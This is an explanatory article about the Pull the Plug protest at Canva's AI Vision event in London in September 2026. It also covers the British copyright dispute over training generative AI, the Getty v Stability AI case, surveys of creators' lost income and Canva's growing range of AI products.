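# Pull the Plug's protest at Canva's AI Vision event in London, September 2026

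## The protest at Canva's London event in September 2026

In September 2026, activists from the British campaign group Pull the Plug disrupted AI Vision, an event on artificial intelligence and creative work that the design software company Canva held at Magazine London, a venue on the Greenwich Peninsula. They protested against the exploitation of creative workers and the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

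Canva is an Australian company whose online software lets people without design training make posters, presentations, videos and social media posts. It is privately held and claims revenue of $4 billion for 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that its last valuation, from an employee share sale, was $42 billion.

Harry Atkinson set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Transformer's report on the group's first large march. On its *About Us* page, the group calls itself non-violent, denies being "anti-AI" and asks the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and then make recommendations or decisions. Most citizens' assemblies only advise, but Pull the Plug wants the government to carry out their decisions, and it promises to convene its own assembly if the government refuses.

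### What is on record about the disruption

No press report of the disruption, statement or video from Pull the Plug, response from Canva or account by an audience member has come to light, so readers cannot check even the outline above against a published source. The public record does not show the exact date, how many activists took part, what they did and said, how long the interruption lasted, how staff and the audience reacted, or whether security guards removed anyone or police made arrests.

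Pull the Plug's home page, *Let People Control AI*, did not mention Canva on 2 December. It advertised a placard-making evening, a national march and a public assembly after the march. The omission proves little, because the page mostly lists coming events and would no longer have included one from September. Pull the Plug also posts on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Bluesky, and a clip of the protest could be on any of them without appearing in a web search. The surviving descriptions of Canva's London event can't show whether the protest happened, because they are invitations published before the event.

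### The two complaints

The complaint about creative workers concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video after learning patterns from very many existing works. Those works are part of its training data, the material a model learns from. Developers gathered much of this data by scraping, or automatically copying material from websites in bulk, mostly without asking the people who made it. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a long article on the British movement against AI, lists the scraping of artists' and writers' work without permission among the technology's hidden harms.

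The grievance is also about income. Once a model can produce an illustration or a page of advertising copy, a client may use it instead of hiring the person who would have done the job, and that person's past work may have helped train the model.

Pull the Plug has made part of this case in its call to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which refers to "the theft of copyright to create large language models", the models that generate text. Whether copying works for training breaks copyright law is in dispute. The call does not mention AI that makes images and layouts, as many of the AI features Canva sells do.

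Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. The concern is about systems far more powerful than graphic design software, and mainly about the companies that build the strongest general-purpose models. Laiba Rehman, a student whom Huck interviewed, put her degree at the University of Leicester on hold because she believes AI could cause human extinction within two years. She volunteers with PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI until effective regulation is in place.

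The second complaint, about extinction, is harder to trace to Pull the Plug. The call to the December march lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres, pressure on public services, invasions of privacy, environmental damage and the effects on marginalised groups, but not extinction. The group does have allies who put extinction first. In February 2026 it helped to organise a London march with PauseAI's British branch, where, PauseAI (2026) reported, marchers called on the heads of AI companies to publicly back a pause in development. Some of Pull the Plug's activists may well share the fear of extinction. But going by the call alone, one would expect them to raise copyright before extinction at a design company's event, and without a recording or leaflet from the day it is impossible to tell how much weight they gave to each.

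### AI Vision

Canva began the AI Vision series in Sydney in 2025, then took it to New York and London. The design journalist Katy Cowan, whom Canva had engaged to host a roundtable in London, announced the event on her website. *AI Vision by Canva* describes a series about "the intersection of AI and human imagination" and promises a day of panels, interactive installations and AI demonstrations, with limited places. Cowan names no other speaker.

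Her page gives the month and the venue but no day. The event was probably on 15 September. The main evidence is a lunch invitation from Canva and Superside, a company that supplies design work to businesses and had recently become a Canva partner. The lunch was at noon that day at a restaurant in Canary Wharf, one Underground stop from the Greenwich Peninsula. The companies told guests they would have time to eat, talk and "still make it into AI Vision without rushing", which only makes sense if the event opened or continued that afternoon. Cowan's calendar also places AI Vision directly after an entry dated 12 September, and Canva launched a major product on the 15th. The same date can be inferred for the protest only if AI Vision lasted a single day, as Cowan's wording suggests.

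The lunch invitation also gives some idea of who attended. Superside addressed it to "creative leaders" whose superiors expect AI to speed everything up and who have to make that happen. Such people run design and marketing teams, and many presumably decide how much work goes to illustrators, photographers and copywriters. If the wider audience resembled the lunch guests, the activists faced the clients and managers of creative workers more than the workers themselves.

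The fullest source on what such an event covers is an account of the New York edition by FIRST, an agency whose staff attended. *Key Insights from Canva’s AI Vision Event in NYC* describes a business conference with a good deal of optimism and a few warnings. A panel with people from Canva, the AI developer Anthropic and the software company Clay concluded that AI is most usable when it is built unobtrusively into familiar software and not advertised as AI. Other speakers thought that companies worry too much about which model to choose and too little about the state of their own data. Alejandro Matamala-Ortiz of Runway, which makes AI video tools, contrasted the Lumière brothers, who used the film camera to record reality, with Georges Méliès, who asked whether it could show things that do not exist.

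Employment did come up in New York, where the AI researcher Sandra Peter described a "tightrope walk" between efficiency and expertise. The audience heard that, by some estimates, generative AI can raise efficiency by more than 60%, but that senior staff who work faster with it may leave junior colleagues with too little practice to build their skills. That is a real concern about creative careers, but the activists' concern is whether anyone asked or paid the people whose work went into the models.

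Speakers that day also presented Granny Spills, a social media personality made entirely with AI, who gained 1.9 million followers in less than a year. FIRST described her as a sign of how large the market for online creators could become and as an opportunity for brands. A performer or scriptwriter could just as easily see her as an example of AI output replacing paid human work.

The account ends on the theme that AI expands what people can do rather than replacing them. It mentions no discussion of where training data comes from or whether AI might endanger human survival. The agency's summary may be incomplete, and the London programme may have differed from New York's. If the two were similar, the activists raised two subjects that the organisers had not put on the agenda.

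### Canva's position in the same month

Canva co-founder Cameron Adams discussed AI and human work in an interview that Fortune (2026) published on 3 September, though not in response to the protest. Adams said that the aim was not to use AI to eliminate the work of creating and refining a design. Adams argued that users cannot simply "hit send" on what AI produces and need somewhere to move things around and change the words. Adams wanted to bring in the "human element" and take Canva "beyond AI slop", meaning careless AI output.

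On 15 September, Canva launched ProSuite, a product for professionals. *Canva launches ProSuite bringing Affinity, Cavalry, Flourish and Leonardo together* (Cowan, 2026) reported that it joins four tools the company had acquired: Affinity for design and photo editing, Cavalry for animation, Flourish for charts and Leonardo for generating images with AI. Canva promised to keep the core tools in Affinity and Cavalry free. In Cowan's view, the company had won a mass market of some 250 million people before turning to creative professionals. In the month of the protest, and perhaps on the same day, Canva was therefore trying to attract the same people the activists said the AI industry exploits.

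Canva has a partial answer to the complaint about training data. It told City AM, for the article *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate*, that people who make templates for its platform, and who already receive a share of revenue, can opt in to having those templates used to train its AI. This meets the complaint about consent for templates, because Canva needs the makers' agreement first, whereas an opt-out rule would let it use their work unless they objected. Illustrators still cannot tell from this policy whether Leonardo, or any outside model that Canva relies on, was trained on pictures scraped elsewhere.

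Canva's comments on jobs were less reassuring than it perhaps intended. City AM quoted a version of the familiar line that AI will not replace marketers, but marketers who use AI will. Taken literally, this means some people will lose their work to colleagues or competitors with better tools. Similarly, Adams's point about editing explains why a person must still finish a design, but not how many people a company will pay to do it. Both remarks are about Canva's customers, while the protest was on behalf of people who may never have used Canva.

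### Main dates

- **End of 2025:** Harry Atkinson sets up Pull the Plug in Britain.
- **28 February 2026:** More than 300 people march past the London offices of AI companies in a protest organised by PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and other groups. PauseAI calls it the largest protest so far to focus on AI.
- **16 April 2026:** Canva launches Canva AI 2.0 in Los Angeles. The company now describes itself as an AI platform with design tools, where it used to be a design platform with AI tools, according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features* (2026).
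- **September 2026, probably the 15th:** Canva holds AI Vision at Magazine London, and Pull the Plug activists disrupt it.
- **13 October 2026:** The date set for Charting Gen AI's *Creators Emergency Summit* at Conway Hall in London, a day of practical advice for creators on defending their livelihoods against generative AI.
- **20 November 2026:** Foley (2026), in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch*, reports that Canva users can now turn its AI off.
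- **5 December 2026:** Hundreds of people join the March Against The Machines through central London, which Pull the Plug organised with the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

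## Creative work and generative AI in Britain, 2022 to 2026

The accusation that AI companies exploit creative workers combines four claims: developers used people's work without consent, without credit and without payment, and they used it to build products that replace the people who made it. British creators have made these claims since 2022, when AI image generators first became widely available. Some of the claims are much better supported than others.

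Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained its original model on billions of images scraped from the internet, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an overview by AIPPI, an association of intellectual property specialists. The company did not ask permission from the people who made the images or pay them, and whether it had to is disputed.

Credit gets less attention. British law gives authors a moral right to be credited for their work, which they can waive but cannot sell. The right is hard to apply to AI, because a generated picture draws a little on each of a vast number of works, too many to list usefully by name. Most campaigners ask instead that developers disclose what they trained on. But moral rights do come up in contracts. CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures*, by researchers from the Alan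 Turing Institute, Queen Mary University of London and the Institute for the Future of Work, describes freelancers under pressure to waive these rights because they cannot get paid work otherwise.

The claim about replacement is the hardest to test, because it depends on what clients would have bought if the technology did not exist.

### From a web page to a generated picture

Suppose an illustrator paints a fox in a yellow raincoat and puts the picture on her website with a caption. She owns the copyright as soon as she has made it and does not need to register it. Most image generators of recent years have used what engineers call a diffusion model. Going by the description of such models in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the fox would pass through roughly these steps:

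1. A crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, finds the picture and records its address and caption.
2. The AI developer, or an organisation that assembles datasets, downloads the picture along with billions of others.
3. Software removes duplicates, filters out harmful images and poor captions, and makes sizes and formats consistent. Often it also compresses each picture, replacing the pixels with a shorter set of numbers that describe features such as shapes and textures.
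4. During training, software adds random speckle, known as noise, to the fox in a series of stages, and the model has to predict the noise so that it can reverse the process. After each attempt the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, according to how closely the cleaned-up picture resembles the original. The caption helps the model connect words such as "fox" and "raincoat" with what they look like.
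5. Months later, somebody types a request for a watercolour of a badger in a raincoat. The model starts from pure noise and removes it stage by stage until a picture appears.

The developer copies the picture of the fox by downloading it, and software copies it again when storing a resized or compressed version. Training also requires temporary copies in the computer's memory. If this copying happens in Britain, the developer generally needs the owner's permission. The law has exceptions for some temporary copies and for data mining in non-commercial research, but a company building a product for sale would struggle to fit all of its copying within them. Producing the picture of the badger is different because the model does not retrieve the picture of the fox to do it.

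The model also does not normally have a stored picture of a fox to retrieve. Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?* quotes an expert report from the main British court case, which explained that diffusion models do not store their training data but "learn the statistics of patterns" associated with the words in the captions. The sizes involved make this believable. An early public version of Stable Diffusion was about four gigabytes and was trained on around two billion captioned images. That leaves about two bytes per image, enough for two letters of plain text.

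Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images, though. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the 350,000 most heavily duplicated images in its training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption and found about a hundred near copies of the originals. That is very few, given that they searched the images most likely to be copied. A famous photograph that appears on thousands of websites has some risk of being reproduced almost exactly, but the risk is very small for a picture of a fox that appears on only one.

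Most illustrators have more reason to worry about imitation than reproduction. Copyright protects how an author expresses something in a particular work, but not the ideas, methods or concepts behind it, and it usually doesn't protect an artist's general style. A picture of a badger in the fox painter's style would probably not infringe her copyright, even if a client bought it instead of one of hers.

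AI can be used to imitate particular works as well as an artist's general style. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, told CNN that an account on the image-sharing site Pinterest had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake profiles through Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), which carried the story, says that Burnham traced the account to Ho Chi Minh City but never found out who ran it. The AI may not have been trained on his work, since many tools let users upload a picture and ask for variations. A rule about training data would therefore not necessarily have protected him.

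### The opt-out proposal and the fight in Parliament

On 17 December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. It set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences for all training, allow data mining under a broad exception to copyright, or allow it unless the owner had opted out. The government preferred the opt-out, combined with rules to make developers more open about their data. The Institute for the Future of Work traces much of the current anger among creators to this proposal.

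An opt-out makes copyright owners responsible for refusing the use of their work. The fox painter could add a machine-readable refusal to her own website, but she could not easily add one to a client's site or to a fan's post of the same picture. A refusal would also come too late for any model developers had already trained. Many creators told the government that the scheme was impractical and that a broad exception would undermine the value of their work.

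The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the opt-out. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many used or adapted template letters from campaigning organisations, so the total is better evidence of how well creators had organised than of public opinion. The proposal also had few firm supporters in AI and research, where some respondents thought it stricter than the rules in competing countries and therefore unlikely to attract developers to Britain.

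Parliament was meanwhile debating the wide-ranging Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, led an attempt to amend it to require AI developers to disclose the copyright works they had used. The Lords backed versions of the amendment more than once, but the House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed them. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the musicians who campaigned against the government's plans.

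Instead of the duty, Kidron and her allies got a compromise that obliged the government to publish a report on AI developers' use of copyright works, as Fairhurst (2026) explains in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*. The Act also required an economic impact assessment. It passed on 19 June 2025 and gave ministers nine months, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*.

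### Getty Images v Stability AI

Many people on both sides hoped the courts would settle the matter first. Getty Images, one of the world's largest image libraries, had sued Stability AI in London, accusing it of training Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures without permission.

Getty withdrew that part of its case during the trial. It accepted that it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade paper Press Gazette. Copyright is territorial, which means that the law of the country where the copying happens applies. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that a company can train a model abroad without being subject to British copyright law.

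Getty continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which roughly covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy", even if someone else made it in another country. Stability had let people in Britain download Stable Diffusion's weights (its parameters), and Getty argued that this amounted to importing an infringing copy.

On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But this model was not one, because it "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, as quoted in the law firm Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy. Getty won a narrow point on trade marks, because some early versions of the software had generated pictures with Getty's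 watermarks.

The judgment was a victory for Stability, and news coverage treated it as one for AI companies generally. But the court did not decide whether a developer breaks the law by downloading pictures in Britain and training on them without a licence.

The case also showed that a legal right may be of little use to someone who cannot afford to enforce it, such as an individual illustrator. Each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025). After the judgment, Getty said in a statement printed by BusinessCloud that even a company with its resources had trouble protecting its work when developers did not have to disclose their data. BusinessCloud also printed a statement from Stability, whose lawyer was pleased with the ruling and pointed out that Getty itself had dropped most of its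 copyright claims.

In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the phrase can cover a model even if it contains no copy. The judge who granted permission thought the point might have far-reaching effects on AI models and on software more generally. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warned beforehand that much would remain open whoever won. No appeal judgment has been found.

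If Getty wins, companies that train models abroad could become liable for distributing them in Britain. The ruling might still not cover a company that keeps its model on a foreign server and lets British customers use it over the internet, because no copy enters the country.

### The government's position since March 2026

The UK government published its report on 18 March 2026 and dropped the opt-out as its preferred policy without choosing a replacement. It said that it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would meet its aims for the economy and the public, and that there was no consensus on how to do so. It promised to gather more evidence, to work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, and not to intervene in the licensing market for the time being.

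Two smaller proposals favoured creators. Since 1988, Britain has given copyright protection to works that a computer generates without a human author, and the government now proposes to remove it. The government also said it would explore new protection against digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face.

*The UK’s Copyright Report* (2026), by the law firm Proskauer, called the outcome a gift to creators. That seems generous, because the law they kept, under which developers generally need their permission, was already in force in 2022 and did not stop the scraping. Creators still cannot find out whose work went into a model or do much about training in another country.

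*Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, asked for a legal duty on AI developers to reveal the copyright works they train on. It passed 10,000 signatures in August 2026, which obliged the government to respond. The government replied on 27 August that ministers were considering what role more transparency could play and would not change copyright law unless they were confident the changes were workable. This was the official position when Pull the Plug disrupted Canva's event a few weeks later.

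By October 2026 it was unclear even which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. In September Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, had told the authors' royalties body ALCS in an interview that the range of creators' concerns was "striking" (ALCS, *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, 2026). On 13 October she wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which department now led on the issue after a reorganisation of government (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas due that summer, an interim report on labelling AI content due that autumn, and the promised review of how creators can control their work online. She asked for a reply by 30 October, but none has come to light.

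Australia ruled out a copyright exception for data mining in October 2025. A year later its government was weighing an opt-out plan similar to the one Britain had abandoned, according to a leak described in IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

### The developers' case and the creators' reply

AI developers argue first that learning is not copying. A student can study a thousand paintings in a gallery and then paint in a similar way without owing anyone a fee, and they say a model does the same thing faster. The expert evidence in the Getty case helps their argument, since it shows that a finished model consists mostly of general patterns, not stored pictures.

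Creators reply that the developer made copies before any learning began, whereas the student did not take home a duplicate of every painting in the gallery. This is a good legal answer, at least in Britain, because downloading a work requires the owner's permission regardless of what the model later keeps. Creators also object to comparing a model to a student, because one student can produce only so many pictures, while a company can sell a model to millions of customers at once. That objection is more about competition than copying, and its strength depends on how much work creators have lost.

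Another argument is that licensing everything would be impractical. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm sympathetic to the creators, accepts that training a large model would technically require billions of licences. Many of the images have no identifiable owner, and negotiating separately for each one would cost far more than it could earn.

Developers don't have to negotiate with each creator separately. Radio stations, for example, pay a collecting society, which holds rights on behalf of many members and divides the money among them. The Indian government has published a proposal that goes further, with a compulsory licence under which developers could train on any lawfully accessed work and would pay into a central fund for rights holders. This would address payment but not consent, because creators could not refuse. Asking first is easier for a company that already knows its contributors,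 such as Canva, which lets template makers opt in.

Large companies have started to make licensing deals. In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement that lets OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, display its images. *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) asked what the agreement meant for the fair treatment of artists. The same worry applies to licensing in general. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* notes that copyright markets already favour very large companies over individual creators, so forcing AI firms to pay might mostly move money from one set of corporations to another. Some small rights holders made a similar point to the government and asked for fairer terms.

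Developers also argue that if Britain insists on licences, it will lose investment and the industry itself, while British creators will still find their work in foreign models. Companies can train a model wherever they like, and several countries make it easier than Britain does. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions for data mining, and the European Union allows commercial data mining unless the copyright owner opts out. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case, and more than 70 copyright cases about AI had reportedly begun there by March 2026.

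The second half of that prediction is probably correct, because it has already come true. The first half is less certain. The UK government wanted AI investment and had an incentive to find evidence that changing copyright law would attract it, yet it reported uncertainty about how much investment a change would secure and how much Britain would gain from it. Its economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrated the likely costs and benefits. Much British AI work adapts models that others have trained elsewhere. That work would continue under either rule, though adapting a model can itself require copyright material.

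Creators respond by pointing to the size of their own industry. Addleshaw Goddard puts the creative industries' annual contribution to the economy at £146 billion, compared with £12 billion for the AI sector. Britain therefore has a lot to lose if the creative industries decline, but these figures are not evidence that AI training will cause a decline. The £146 billion also includes software companies and other businesses that may gain from AI.

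Evidence about lost work matters in court as well as in politics. American courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use, including the effect on the market for the original work, so a creator who can show that AI output is taking customers has a stronger case on that factor.

### What the creators' surveys found

The best-known British evidence is *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*, a report launched in London on 29 January 2026 by the actors' union Equity and four professional bodies, for authors, illustrators, photographers and musicians. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* gives their combined membership as more than 80,000. The MP Vaz names Rachel Drury as the report's author in *Brave New World?*, an account of a later meeting in Parliament.

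The organisations openly took the creators' side. In its press release, AOP's *Brave New World?* (2026), the photographers' association described generative AI as "industrial-scale theft" that could bring about the collapse of the creative industries' core. The report claims evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. The organisations drew this evidence from separate surveys, each carried out by one organisation in its own profession, and from published information.

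The most widely quoted results come from a summary in MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) and from a speech that Isabelle Doran, who runs the photographers' association, gave to a meeting of journalists in Parliament on 8 June 2026. She added results from a newer survey of photographers, which The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) reported.

| Who answered | What they reported | Account |
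|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | A third had lost commissions because of AI | MLex |
| Musicians | Incomes falling by half | MLex |
| Photographers, 2025 | 58% had lost commissions to generative AI, with an average loss in turnover of £14,000 | The Freelance |
| Photographers, 2026 | 58% had lost commissions, with an average loss in turnover of £35,000 | The Freelance |

People usually quote these figures without the number of respondents or the wording of the question, though both affect how much the figures can show. "Have you ever lost a commission to AI?" and "Did AI reduce your income last year?" would produce different percentages from the same photographers. The figure for musicians is particularly hard to interpret because it could describe a typical respondent or only some respondents.

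The five organisations also say that 99% of creatives report that AI companies have scraped their work without permission. Doran gave the same percentage for photographers alone. Very few people can check whether their work was scraped, because most developers do not publish their training data. The Institute for the Future of Work is more careful, and says that most creatives believe it has happened to them. That belief is reasonable for anyone who has kept a portfolio online for years, because developers collected images by the billion.

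In her speech, Doran multiplied the survey's average loss of about £35,000 by her association's 3,000 members to calculate that they had lost £104 million. If the average covers only the 58% who had lost commissions, the total should be about £60 million.

Doran then applied the loss to the estimated 50,000 professional photographers in Britain and arrived at £1.745 billion, later raised to £1.88 billion. The larger figure works out at £37,600 per photographer. By her own account, the median photographer's turnover is only about £38,000, while her association's members are high-end professionals who average £117,000. Doran said that not all photographers would be in the same position, but the national total is unreliable because the typical British photographer cannot plausibly have lost about a year's turnover.

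Even the percentages for her own members need care, because members choose whether to respond, and someone who has just lost a client to AI has more reason to fill in a survey about AI than someone whose year went normally. Suppose, as an illustration, that 300 of the 3,000 members replied and 174 of them, or 58%, had lost commissions. If the 300 were typical, 58% of all members had lost work. If everyone who had lost work replied, the real share was under 6%. The survey alone cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

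A survey of members can also miss the people worst affected, because a photographer who has given up the trade has probably stopped paying for membership. Such surveys may therefore understate the harm as well as overstate it.

Respondents also often have to guess why they lost work, because clients who stop calling rarely explain. A client may have started using AI, cut its marketing budget or found a cheaper photographer. Some respondents will know they lost a job to AI because the client told them or they saw the generated picture in the finished advertisement, while others will have inferred it from a bad year.

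Such surveys are still useful because they show that the problem exists and what form it takes, and can do so before it appears in official statistics. The rise in photographers' average losses from £14,000 to £35,000 in a year is more informative than either figure alone, provided that similar people answered similar questions both times. It suggests that photographers who were already losing work began to lose more jobs, or larger ones.

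CREAATIF's researchers heard from 335 freelancers through workshops and surveys, with help from four unions. Like the membership surveys, the project can't show how common a problem is across the whole workforce. It also found that some freelancers keep their clients, but their job has become correcting or finishing AI output for less money. A question about lost commissions would miss this, because an illustrator in that position could truthfully answer that she had lost none.

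### Evidence from freelance marketplaces

Economists have avoided some of these problems by using records from online marketplaces where clients hire freelancers. The records show what clients did and do not depend on who chose to answer a questionnaire.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed freelancers on one large platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared freelancers in occupations that the chatbot could easily affect, such as writing and editing, with those in occupations where it was less useful, since a general slump would hit both groups. Freelancers in the exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would have, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%. The effects were similar after the release of AI image generators. A strong record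 did not protect freelancers, and there were some signs that the most successful suffered more.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) counted job advertisements and found larger effects. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate had fallen by 21% relative to those for jobs that depended on manual skills. Advertisements for image-creation jobs fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, but more freelancers were competing for each one.

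Both studies had a comparison group, which makes them much better evidence of substitution than the membership surveys. They cannot supply the missing British figures, because the platforms are international and many of their jobs are small and low-paid compared with the work of a photographer who turns over £117,000 a year. The studies also describe the first months of tools that have since improved enormously, giving clients more reason to switch. The 17% fall in advertisements for image work by 2023 therefore does not show how large the fall was by 2026.

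### Music that few people play

Deezer, a French music streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone inflated the play counts, typically with bots, to collect royalties.

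Audiences do not necessarily abandon human work when large amounts of AI work appear. If musicians' incomes really have fallen by half, listeners switching to AI songs on Deezer cannot be the main reason.

Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its figures partly reflect the success of that policy. A service that promoted AI music, which might suit it if the tracks were cheaper, could see a much higher share. The figures also leave out music made with some help from AI, and work that never depended on streaming, such as a jingle or the background track to a company's training video.

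That commissioned work has more in common with illustration and commercial photography. On a streaming service, listeners can choose from millions of other songs, and an AI song usually fails to attract them. A marketing manager who needs one picture for a brochure makes a single choice, usually before any customer has seen the result. If the manager finds a generated image good enough, the illustrator loses the whole fee, even if hardly anyone looks at the brochure.

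## Canva's move into AI, 2023 to September 2026

Canva aims its products at customers such as a marketing manager who needs one picture for a brochure, and its newer AI tools can produce the words and layout as well. It brings AI to a very large number of people who commission or make designs, though it does not build the most powerful general-purpose AI. Gordon (2026), in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, cited an analysis by the investment firm a16z that ranked Canva third among the world's generative AI websites by monthly users, ahead of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

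### Magic Studio, 2023

Canva released Magic Write, which drafts text, in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared (Goldman, 2024, *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn*). It later added tools that generate images, video and whole presentations, and in October 2023 it launched a collection of AI tools as Magic Studio. At the time, the company was wary of using "AI" in its advertising and preferred "magic".

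The launch came shortly after the Hollywood writers' strike, and Canva tried to reassure the designers, illustrators and photographers who supply its library. Startup Daily reported that Canva would set aside $200 million over three years for contributors who let it train AI on their work, and that it pledged to use only work from those who opted in.

Canva co-founder Cameron Adams also said that the company had not trained the new Magic Studio products on its contributors' work, according to techyes' *Canva magic studio ai design new tools* (2023), a copy of a report by The Verge. His statement implies that the training data for those tools came from elsewhere, probably from people who had no contract with Canva and no claim on the fund.

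### Leonardo.ai, 2024

In July 2024 Canva announced that it would buy Leonardo.ai, an Australian image-generation company with more than 19 million users. The accusation that AI companies exploit creative workers applies to Canva most strongly in this purchase, because Leonardo had launched its service with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI trained on billions of scraped images.

By the time of the purchase, Leonardo had also released its own model, Phoenix. Adams told Goldman that Phoenix was trained on "publicly available" data and Creative Commons material, which creators let others reuse under certain conditions. But "publicly available" only means that anyone can find a work online, which includes work on an illustrator's website. Goldman pointed out that there was no proof that Phoenix's training data excluded scraped copyright works. No list of that data has become public since.

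Adobe, a competitor that makes Photoshop, criticises other companies for relying on the same phrase. Its *Commitments to creators* calls it unfair to train on work collected from the web without permission, and says Adobe trains its Firefly models only on licensed work and work whose copyright has expired. Adobe has a commercial reason to draw this contrast, but if its account is accurate, a large company can build an image generator without scraping.

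Leonardo also lets customers train a small model on pictures they upload, for example to keep the same character in every image. This could help an illustrator working on a series, or a client who has bought a few of her pictures and wants more like them without paying her. Leonardo has no easy way to check who made the uploaded pictures.

In March 2024, before the purchase, the news site 404 Media reported that Leonardo did too little to stop users from generating pornographic images of real people without their consent. Adams said Leonardo had since done a lot to tighten its systems, and by July some users were complaining that its filters blocked harmless requests.

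### Canva AI 2.0, 2026

Canva launched its own model for layouts in October 2025. According to TechCrunch's *Canva launches its own design model*, Canva trained the model on its own design elements, and the model generates designs with editable layers. Mediaweek's *Canva’s new AI suite sparks agency jitters* reported that month that advertising agencies were already nervous about what such tools would do to creative jobs.

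Canva AI 2.0 followed on 16 April 2026, at first as a research preview for a limited number of users. With this launch, Canva began to call itself an AI platform with design tools. Adams went a little further at the Cannes Lions advertising festival that summer, describing Canva as an AI company that happens to do design, according to The News International's *We're now an AI company, not a design one, says Canva cofounder* (2026).

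| Date | Monthly users | Revenue and AI use | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Over 190 million | Not given | Goldman |
| Mid-2025 | 230 million | AI tools used more than 16 billion times in total | City AM |
| October 2025 | 260 million | Annual recurring revenue projected to reach $4 billion | Mediaweek |
| April 2026 | Over 265 million, with over 31 million paid users | Annualised revenue of $4 billion, $500 million of it from business customers; AI use tripled in a year | BusinessWorld |

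The 16 billion uses appear to include one-click edits such as removing a video's background, so they are not a count of generated designs.

Users of Canva's new system type or speak a request, such as Canva's example of planning a campaign across several channels for a company's latest summer products. The software selects the Canva tools the job needs and runs them in turn, dividing the work among more than a dozen agents, programs that each handle a particular kind of task. If the user has connected a Gmail, Slack or Google Drive account, the system can search it for details. It applies the company's fonts and colours, uses stored information about the user's earlier designs, and produces the campaign material in the required formats.

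Gilbane's *Canva introduces Canva AI 2.0* (2026) explains that Canva AI builds a design out of separate objects, so the user can retype the headline or swap the photograph without changing anything else. Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0* attributes this ability to Canva's Design Model. An ordinary image generator returns a flat picture, so changing one word may mean generating the whole picture again.

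AI that makes designs easy to edit may threaten designers more than AI that makes more attractive pictures. A client with a slightly wrong flat image may still pay someone to fix it, but an office worker can often fix a design made of editable parts. *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* (2026), the research firm Forrester's advice to marketing executives, presents it as an advantage that staff can produce good first drafts "without waiting on content or creative professionals".

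Canva owns the Design Model and Leonardo's models, but it also depends on other companies. Anthropic says that Canva AI uses its model Claude and serves tens of millions of people a month. Canva Code turns a written request into a web page or a simple game. At the April launch, it ran on an older version of Claude, 3.7 Sonnet, according to The Letter Two (2026). Canva also names OpenAI as a supplier for its AI products.

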